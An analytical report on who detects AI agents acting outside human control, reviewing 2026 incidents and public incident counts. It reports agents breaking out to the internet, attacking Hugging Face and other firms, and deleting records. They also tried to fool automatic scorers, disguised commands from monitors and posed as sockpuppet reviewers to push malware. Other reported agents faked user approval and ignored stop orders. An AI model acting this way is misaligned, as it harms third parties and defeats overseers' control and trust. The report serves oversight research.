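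### Why the companies that run large models see most

The study's boldest claim comes from a cybersecurity director it interviewed, who called monitoring inference traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. According to the director, the most capable models need at least eight to 16 specialised processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few companies offer such machines at scale, so an agent that depends on a top model must send its reasoning through one of them. The study calls this the inference chokepoint. Newer models also get more of their ability from long chains of reasoning while they work, which sends more traffic through these companies.

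The argument is sound, within limits. An agent that steals computing power can operate without a bank account, but it still needs a model. The company providing the model may also have the customer's account, payment details and requests, which together reveal far more than the connection alone, and it can close the account.

Ordinary citizens cannot look up strangers' internet traffic. An employer or internet provider can see that a computer on its network contacted a model company, and a technically minded person can check the connections leaving their own home network. Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders can monitor these connections "without privileged access or regulatory powers", but elsewhere they name cloud companies and sellers of model access as the ones who can see these traces. They also suggest that policymakers find out whether the connection records that British internet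 providers must keep for a year could be analysed in anonymous form, which would be unnecessary if everyone could see the signal. This kind of monitoring is independent of AI developers only if someone else with access to the networks agrees to do it.

Even with access, the signal would be hard to interpret. So many programmers and businesses now use these models that heavy traffic means little by itself, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. A security engineer told the team that the industry had tried for years to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and "never really succeeded at that". A model company might therefore handle an escaped system's traffic for some time without recognising it. Even if the company did notice, the public would depend on it to disclose what it had found.

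### From the cloud to privately owned machines

Fewer parties can see what an agent does as more of its work moves onto machines owned by one person or organisation. Bollinger and colleagues compare four arrangements. When a business runs its agent in the cloud, the business, the cloud company and the model company can all have records. When an agent is built into a product, the vendor has the fullest view because it sees activity across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. Many coding agents act on the user's computer but send their reasoning to a model company, so the owner and the model company each see only part of the activity. When an agent runs entirely on private hardware with a downloaded model, there is no model company involved and no bill for its reasoning, so only the machine's owner can inspect it.

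This loss of visibility mainly affects companies and any regulator that might ask them for data. Ordinary people can see very little to begin with, since even a system running in the cloud is almost opaque from outside unless somebody leaves a control panel or log file exposed. But they are affected indirectly, because a company can't disclose a problem it can't see. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relied on developers' tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Detection is weaker still for openly available models, because other people can run and alter them with limited oversight. The researchers recommend that governments track computing resources.

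Some privately run model servers are exposed to the internet by mistake. According to the security company Sysdig, researchers have counted about 175,000 that anyone online can reach, in more than 130 countries. Finding a server doesn't reveal whose work it is doing. Owners can also struggle to tell what is running on their own machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a tool for finding unapproved agents on office computers, argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from ordinary software on a programmer's machine.

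For now, hardware limits the problem. A software engineer told Bollinger's team that models running on consumer machines costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart", and rising memory prices are making better machines more expensive. This limit will last only until smaller machines can run models good enough to keep themselves going, and it doesn't apply to organisations that own powerful hardware. If an agent runs on private machines, reports from the people who deal with it may be the only outside record of its activity.

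### What an ordinary person might notice

**Unexplained charges.** A small firm might find thousands of dollars of AI use on its cloud bill that nobody there recognises. The usual cause is theft by people, though leaked passwords and agents that an employee forgot to turn off also cause surprise bills. Techzine reported that decoy systems set up by security researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions from a single campaign between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The criminals behind it found other people's AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. If an escaped AI had added ten sessions a day, they would have made up about 1% of the total, and its victims' bills would have looked like those of the criminals' victims.

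Knowing that an AI was responsible for an attack would not tell a victim whether humans had lost control of it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. A victim of such an operation would see the same charges whether a criminal had launched the agent or it had started on its own. The victim can cancel the stolen password and stop the charges, but would still not know whether anyone can stop the agent elsewhere.

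**Odd accounts and messages.** A stranger with no history might offer to pay someone to rent a server, open an account or complete a test that checks whether a user is human. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI models persuaded people to solve such tests for them in METR's 2023 evaluations. However, fraudsters have long paid people to open bank accounts and pass on money, and their messages look much the same. Most fake profiles belong to spammers, scammers and marketers, many of whom now use AI to write their text, so fluent AI-written text is not evidence that an AI controls the account.

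People also pretend to be AI. Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents alone, drew attention for its members' posts, but later analysis suggested that humans ran or directed a significant share of the accounts. One of the study's interviewees warned that dramatic stories about AI "going rogue" can serve a company's marketing. An account's claim to have escaped human control is therefore weak evidence that it has. Confirmation from the company running the model that it had tried and failed to cut the account's access would be stronger evidence.

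**Suspicious code contributions.** Much of the world's software depends on free components that volunteers maintain in public, where anyone can propose a change and everyone can read it. This makes code the most open of the three places to look. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do, and an interviewee described an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to a public project. But programmers routinely leave coding agents running unattended, so round-the-clock work usually comes from an agent that someone left on overnight. Poor or invented contributions often come from people who want to improve their CVs. The public record may also be getting less complete, because programmers increasingly keep AI-altered code to themselves when they don't trust it enough to put their names on it.

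Deliberate sabotage has a human precedent too. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. An account named Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions and winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer before adding the backdoor. Many security experts suspect a state was behind the account, but nobody has publicly established who was. A volunteer could find malicious code from a similar account in the same way today. To learn whether a person or an AI was running the account, though, they would need the hosting site's records, and perhaps an AI company's.

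## Who noticed the AI break-ins of summer 2026

In late July 2026 a volunteer maintaining a free software project rejected a stranger's code contribution, judging it malicious. The stranger was an AI agent that the British government was testing. Over that summer and autumn the public learned of a series of cases in which agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Britain's AISI had targeted real outside systems, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. None was loss of control in the narrow sense, since people could stop the agents once they knew about them. The organisations involved have released enough dates to work out who noticed what, and how long it took.

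### An AI attacker without an owner

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public report of the break-ins. The company had found an intruder in the systems that process the datasets on its platform and had already concluded that an autonomous AI agent was running the attack from beginning to end. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts had detected the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company told the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

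The company did not know whose agent it was. It suggested that someone had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or used a freely downloadable model that had none. In both cases, it wrongly assumed that an attacker had chosen the model and set it to work, though this was a reasonable guess in July 2026.

Accounts of the attack disagree about when it began. Fortune (2026) dates it from 9 July, while OpenAI places the compromise of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own timeline resolves the disagreement. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a part of it that covers activity from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agent spent the early part of that period setting itself up on a third party's infrastructure, and entered Hugging Face only afterwards. In *A technical timeline of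 the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reproduces another passage, which gives the time inside the company as "roughly two and a half days". Counting back from the afternoon of 13 July puts the break-in at Hugging Face in the early hours of 11 July. The campaign therefore began on 9 July, and Hugging Face told the public seven days later, five days after the break-in.

11 July was a Saturday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signals, but nobody took the alerts seriously enough to piece them together while the attack was running. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

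The harm was modest. The intruder read some search records and five datasets that appear to contain test challenges and solutions, and took a number of passwords and keys. OpenAI reports that the intruder also accessed four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets that its customers use, so ordinary users had no sign of the break-in until a blog post about it.

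OpenAI read that post too. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on its research systems, and on 20 July staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the intruder had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI found out that it was the attacker. Hugging Face also reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

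The public learned whose agents they were from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, 12 days after the campaign began and five days after the victim, Hugging Face, published its post. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of what the agents did on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's post.

Hugging Face could tell from its own records that an AI was at work, but OpenAI's records were also needed to establish that no person had ordered the attack. Most companies would have learned less. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target, an AI company that already used AI to defend itself.

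### Nine weeks inside OpenAI

In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI described the events leading up to the July attack, starting in May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to break out to the internet. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found and replied to notes there, and within days they had an improvised message board. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet.

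OpenAI staff saw parts of this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the alert and the message board to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the server. Responders found an intruder's account with administrator rights, took the server offline, and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

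The delays are much longer if counted from the events of May. The alert that finally set off a full investigation came on 19 July, 72 days after the first attempt and 54 days after the first successful internet access. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The public first heard about the events of May on 5 August, 89 days after they began, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

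Very little of this was visible to outsiders at the time. The overloaded server was for internal research, so customers had no outage. OpenAI reported a security flaw to the server software's maker on 6 July, but such reports are routine. The software's public release notes later credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. A reader would more likely have seen this as good security work than as a sign that AI agents had been breaking in.

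Outsiders first got a proper look at the end of July, when METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

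These findings changed the public account of how many agents were involved and why they did it. Hugging Face's timeline describes "the agent", which gave readers no reason to suspect several hundred. Hugging Face and OpenAI had also both said that the purpose was to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them. For five weeks, the public had therefore known who was responsible but had been given a doubtful explanation of the motive.

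The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. All the cases were small, but they mean that even the company's internal record was not entirely reliable. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Their check did not cover who noticed first. The events in training and OpenAI's response were outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the late-May observation and the dismissed alert. It had little reason to invent them, since they reflect badly on the company, but it might have had reason to leave others out.

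### A refused contribution and a network alert

Members of the public did more in AISI's case than in any of the others. The institute ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. (The Institute for Security and Technology gives 15 out of 17, which does not match AISI's count.) AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

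In the most serious run, between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes AISI's technical paper on what happened next. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under false names. A stranger who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When somebody warned in the public discussion that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then posted a favourable "independent" review from a second account.

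Anyone could have read that exchange and seen strangers arguing over a suspicious contribution, which happens in open-source projects without any AI involved. The maintainer and the others stopped the attack without knowing that the two accounts belonged to one agent in a government laboratory, which the discussion gave them no way to know. They may have suspected that an AI had written the code, since AISI credits "caution around AI-generated code" with part of the good outcome, but plenty of people submit AI-written code.

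AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No monitor covered the exercise itself. Staff began checking within minutes and ended every run within an hour. The agent had time to dispute the public warning, so the warning probably came before this alert.

AISI published its findings on 4 August, ten days after the activity began and seven after the alert. It found no resulting harm, and GitHub, the site hosting the project, helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. The institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. It is encouraging that one maintainer looked carefully, but an agent could send the same contribution to a thousand projects, and some of their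 maintainers would be tired or away.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Nobody outside Anthropic had complained about its models when the company began searching its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three incidents the next day. It began telling the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. The earliest dated from April, three to four months before the public heard of it.

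None of the victims had noticed the break-ins. In the case Anthropic considered worst, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company later reported that the model had also deleted records. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Machines on the internet constantly receive automated scans, so the scanning gave people little reason to be suspicious.

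The remaining case did set off a defence. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to test them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI recognised the package as malware, which it deals with regularly, but nobody knew that Mythos 5 was behind it until Anthropic read its own logs.

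The July count was too low, so a first public count from any of these companies is best read as a minimum. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, more than seven months earlier. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity.

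Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because someone had left an internet connection open and the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought Mythos 5 had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered, one item at a time, they judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions.

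Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the same way, because the reasoning led it to classify nothing as real. Outsiders who receive only a company's summary of that reasoning are even less able to spot such an incident.

### Cases that journalists brought out

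Meta's case became public through a press report, The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed it on 5 August. A spokesperson told CNN that a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

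Google took longer to disclose its break-ins. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular was running. According to Willison, Google knew by July but said nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked, then confirmed the break-ins on 18 September. The public therefore found out at least 49 days after Google did. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it identified the target as real. The same reasoning would have allowed Anthropic not to disclose the case of the research model that stopped on its own.

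Irregular also ran the tests behind Anthropic's incidents and one that OpenAI disclosed in August, in which a model attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional target. The Institute for Security and Technology asked whether incidents at several laboratories meant that AI had crossed a shared capability threshold. The shared contractor is a simpler explanation for many of them, but not for the attack on Hugging Face or the AISI case.

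Anthropic had described some of its agents' activity on outside websites without naming the sites. In October the New York Times reported, citing two people, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. A clerk looking at the forms would have had no particular reason to suspect AI.

### Traces that had been public since May

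Some of the evidence had been on open websites all along. In early September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Willison dates the first test edits to 11 May. OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby software, in May. Three of the four researchers revealed that attack about a week after the wiki report.

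The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. It found edits by the agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to its database service. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, nearly five months before the foundation published its findings. Many were on sandbox pages, where people try out editing, so a strange message there would be unlikely to surprise a visitor.

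OpenAI's agents also left traces at Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July break-in there. OpenAI says that on 26 May the agents used strangers' accounts to set up a repository and a small application on the platform, and that it has no evidence connecting this work to the July attack.

These are the most hopeful cases for public detection, because people without access to OpenAI's systems found the activity and linked it to the company. But they found it late, after the pages had been open to everyone for about four months. It probably helped that OpenAI had by then described agents leaving one another messages, so people knew what to look for.

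### Tests, tasks and the Level 2 rating

The agents in the hacking tests were told to break into things, with some of their usual safeguards off, so their behaviour is little evidence of how often a customer's chatbot would do the same. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about the safeguards in its products. Many of the agents were also stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

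However, some of these incidents happened outside hacking tests. The agents on the wikis were training for web research, and the trouble inside OpenAI began with a spreadsheet and a missing file. An office worker could easily give an agent a job like that.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. The same is broadly true at OpenAI, where the agents were trying to get a passing score. But some of them put their own tasks aside to collect access and information for the group, and some joined experiments that could make them fail their own tests. This went beyond following instructions too literally, but it was far from seeking power.

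Detection was probably easier under these test conditions than it would be against an agent that had really escaped. According to Fortune, most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, which made the intrusion easier to notice. Most of the other victims still missed their break-ins. The companies could reconstruct events months later because they had kept transcripts of nearly everything their agents did. If a system were running on somebody else's machines, its developer would not have those transcripts.

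The Institute for Security and Technology chose its Level 2 rating on 6 August because the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems, and because the cases shared one indicator, acquiring resources without permission. It considered AISI's case the most worrying because the agent had combined several kinds of behaviour and tried to manipulate people. In all the cases it examined, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet.

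That rating came before the news about the wikis, RubyGems, Google and Anthropic's January case, and before METR and Redwood counted the agents. The later evidence strengthens the argument for Level 3, which requires a consistent pattern across different uses. But it does not show that the behaviour is becoming more common, since most of the newly revealed incidents happened before the July attack, and more people were searching for such incidents after July.

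### Who noticed first

The delays in the table run from the first known activity to the first public mention of it. Where a company gave only a month, the delay is given as a range that allows for any day in that month.

| Case | Began | First to notice | First public word | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 July; inside the company from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 7 days; 12 until OpenAI was named |
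| Activity inside OpenAI | 8 May | An OpenAI team, late May | OpenAI, 5 August | 89 days |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | Probably people on GitHub; AISI on 28 July | AISI, 4 August | 10 days |
| Anthropic's malicious package | April or later | PyPI's automatic security, within about an hour | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 120 days |
| Anthropic's other break-ins found in July | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 120 days |
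| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September | 221 to 251 days |
| Meta's break-in | Unknown | Unknown | The Information; Meta confirmed on 5 August | Unknown |
| Google's three break-ins | May | Google, by July | Google, 18 September, after a reporter asked | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | 11 May | Outside researchers | The researchers, early September | About 4 months |
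| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | 12 May | Wikimedia Foundation, once it searched | The foundation, early October | Nearly 5 months |

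## Misbehaviour that users report in public

Most people whose systems the agents touched in summer 2026 had not chosen to use them. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can more easily notice trouble, because they know what instructions they gave and often have a record of the conversation. Many users post these records on X. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from AISI, collects the posts and counts the credible cases.

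The Observatory uses "loss of control" loosely, for cases in which an AI system appears to act against its user's wishes or to hide what it is doing. It found nothing catastrophic in its first five months of data.

### From a post on X to a counted incident

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) sets out the four-step method and applies it to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

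1. A program searches X for posts that mention AI together with either a word suggesting misconduct ("gaslight", "without permission") or a sign of alarm, such as a skull emoji. The post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap, fast language model throws out the posts that clearly have nothing to do with the subject. Its instructions tell it to keep anything doubtful. It removed 94.6% and left 183,420, which the study's summary calls transcripts.
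3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post with its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions tell it to give 0 to a post with no transcript, and to mark down ordinary errors, jokes, advertising and behaviour that the user provoked. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation has to be less plausible. The behaviour can still be minor, or the evidence partial. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
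4. Software merges posts about the same event, first by similar wording and then by product, type of action and date. The researchers then checked every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude. This left 698 incidents.

The last step matters because a single story can spread widely. One deleted inbox accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

About three quarters of the incidents (516) got the minimum score of 5. Only 30 scored 7 or higher, the level at which the evidence should satisfy a sceptical AI safety researcher, and none scored 9. The count also includes behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as an agent openly disobeying. The Guardian's description of "nearly 700 real-world cases of AI scheming", which Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* repeats, is therefore too strong.

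To check the scoring, the researchers had two experts rate 52 posts and compared their ratings with those of nine language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. This is a good result, but the researchers picked the 52 posts to include plenty of clear examples, and genuine cases are very rare in the real data. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 400, it would let through about 460, or about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out that error rate.

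### What the users saw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to an agent built with OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model operate a person's accounts. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails and carried on when she told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by TechBriefly (2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

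In the only incident to score 8, the victim wasn't using an agent. An AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. Some press coverage wrongly called Shambaugh the agent's "human controller".

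Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a more recent and very minor case. An OpenClaw agent working for an Australian gym member removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place. The user had not asked for this and did not know about it. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other person's position, and that person would have had no reason to suspect that an AI was responsible.

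In other cases, agents fake their users' consent, which is more worrying because companies rely on human approval to control agents. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) describes agents that inserted fake user messages into a conversation. One faked an instruction, in its user's writing style, to delete a folder of source code. A user can catch this only by rereading the log and noticing a message they never typed.

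Most of the harm in the first five months was small or reversible, with some expensive exceptions. In one case, Claude Code deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. In another, somebody persuaded an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency treasury to hand over tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions or poor judgement could explain the worst of these cases at least as well as scheming.

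### The count from October to August

The Observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in the last month of the study, 4.9 times as many. It released newer figures on 28 August 2026. The daily rates below make periods of different lengths comparable.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
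| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The running total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. Press reports leave it unclear whether that includes the cases from late 2025.

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) bases its headline on the rise between June and July, but June was a low point. July had slightly fewer incidents than the 32 days to 12 March, and the record rate in early August was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day, which the Observatory recorded in March.

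Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated that the incident count was growing by about 47% a month. If that growth had continued, there would have been nearly 70 incidents a day by early August, six times the actual number. Most of the growth happened over one winter, and the count has since halved and recovered.

### More misbehaviour, or more people to notice it

The number of public reports could rise because AI systems are behaving worse. It could also rise because more people are using them, or because people are using agents that can delete a database, while older chatbots could only describe how to do it. People may also be paying more attention and posting about things they would once have ignored.

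Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the last explanation by measuring the volume of discussion. The number of posts that passed the first screening, a rough gauge of discussion about scheming, rose from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last, a factor of 1.7. General complaints about AI rose by a factor of 1.3. Dividing the 4.9-fold increase by 1.7 leaves a roughly 2.9-fold increase that the growth in discussion does not explain. In a statistical model that adjusts for both kinds of post, the growth rate falls from 47% a month to roughly 27%.

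The 1.7 figure is good evidence that the rise in reported incidents is not just more online chatter, but it does not account for growth in the number of agents in use. If one agent session in 10,000 led to a credible post, 650,000 sessions would produce 65 incidents and 3.19 million would produce 319, with no change in how any agent behaves. Growth on that scale is plausible, because OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and several new coding models followed in the next four months. A drug regulator can compare patients' reports of side effects with the number of prescriptions. The Observatory cannot make a similar comparison, because only the AI companies know how many sessions their agents run.

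The adjustment for attention isn't complete either. A complaint can reach the threshold if it includes a clear screenshot, but should get 0 without one. If users learned to attach better evidence, the count would therefore rise faster than the amount of discussion. Many may have learned to do so from Yue's story, which spread during the last month of the study. The July increase has a similar problem, because it coincided with the news about Hugging Face and OpenAI, which gave people a reason to check their own agents' logs. Press reports of the July count also include no measure of discussion for comparison.

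The growth up to March is best explained by agents reaching many more people, perhaps with some worsening of behaviour that the data can't isolate. The researchers themselves list wider use, more capable models and changed reporting habits as possible causes. That caution was lost in some retellings. beSpacific's *AI Models Are Disobeying Humans 500% More Than Six Months Ago* presents the result as a rate of disobedience, which nobody has measured. (An increase of 4.9 times is also 390% more, not 500%.)

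The severity of the incidents may be more informative than their number. Eastern Eye reports that a growing proportion of cases involve serious deception or misalignment. More users would produce more incidents of every kind without making the average incident worse. However, the average incident might become worse if more users give agents access to important systems, and people are also most likely to post dramatic stories.

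### Fakes, confessions and malfunctions

Anyone can edit a screenshot. Links to shared conversations are much harder to fake because the chatbot company hosts the page, but they cover only ordinary chats. Much of what agents do happens in coding tools and on people's own machines, so screenshots are often the only evidence of it. The scoring model gives lower scores to posts that look implausible or promotional, but this would not catch a dull, realistic forgery. A genuine transcript can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier instruction that provoked the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting whoever posted the transcript in important cases.

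A few forgeries would not change the overall trend much. The reliance on X is a bigger weakness because it affects all the Observatory's numbers. Most of the reports in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, which probably explains why deleted files and unauthorised code changes are so prominent, while hospitals, schools and government offices hardly appear. Many professionals can't share their transcripts because they are confidential. The count would also fall if developers moved to another site, even if their agents behaved no better.

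Screenshots of an AI system admitting to misbehaviour are weak evidence that it happened. A commenter on Slashdot told a chatbot that it had broken a rule by deleting a lot of files, although neither the files nor the rule existed. The chatbot apologised, took full responsibility and explained where it had gone wrong. A missing folder is much better evidence of a deletion than a chatbot's apology. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn about cases that rest on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

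People who agree on the facts of an incident may still disagree about its cause. The Observatory files the deletion of Yue's emails under misalignment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives Yue's own explanation, that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. If so, the agent did not defy her rule about asking first, because it no longer had that rule. This explains why the agent started deleting emails better than it explains why it ignored her orders to stop. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to calling agents "rogue" because doing so treats software like a person and hides the real issues. Calling an agent's behaviour "scheming" carries the same risk when the likely cause is a lost instruction.

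For someone worried about losing control, though, the motive is only part of the question. Yue could stop the agent in person but not remotely, and that matters whether it was scheming or had forgotten her instruction. The incident would have been much more serious if the agent had been running on a computer she could not reach.

### Incident databases and the news

Two older public collections cover AI failures of every kind. Editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from published reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. Both are valuable for harms that make the news, such as deepfake scams and robotaxi crashes, but they are likely to miss incidents too minor for a newspaper to report, such as an agent changing a programmer's settings without asking.

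*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Only 11 are in the category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those concern criminals using AI. The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. The counts aren't directly comparable, because incidents in the database are expected to involve a documented harm, while the Observatory includes minor acts of disobedience. But the gap is large enough to support the finding by Shaffer Shane and colleagues that the database had captured only a small fraction of their cases.

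The database can also be slow. Its entry on Yue's emails gives 23 February as the date of the event but was created on 18 June, 115 days later. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, was in the archive within weeks. Both delays and apparent trends depend on what the editors have time for. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, by Atherton (2025)'s numbering, and its intake grew by nearly half in nine months. Atherton warns against reading such changes as a measure of harm. One large cluster in the 2026 batch, for example, exists because he decided to search Kosovo's local press. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the same archive by type and severity, which makes patterns easier to see but cannot add missing cases.

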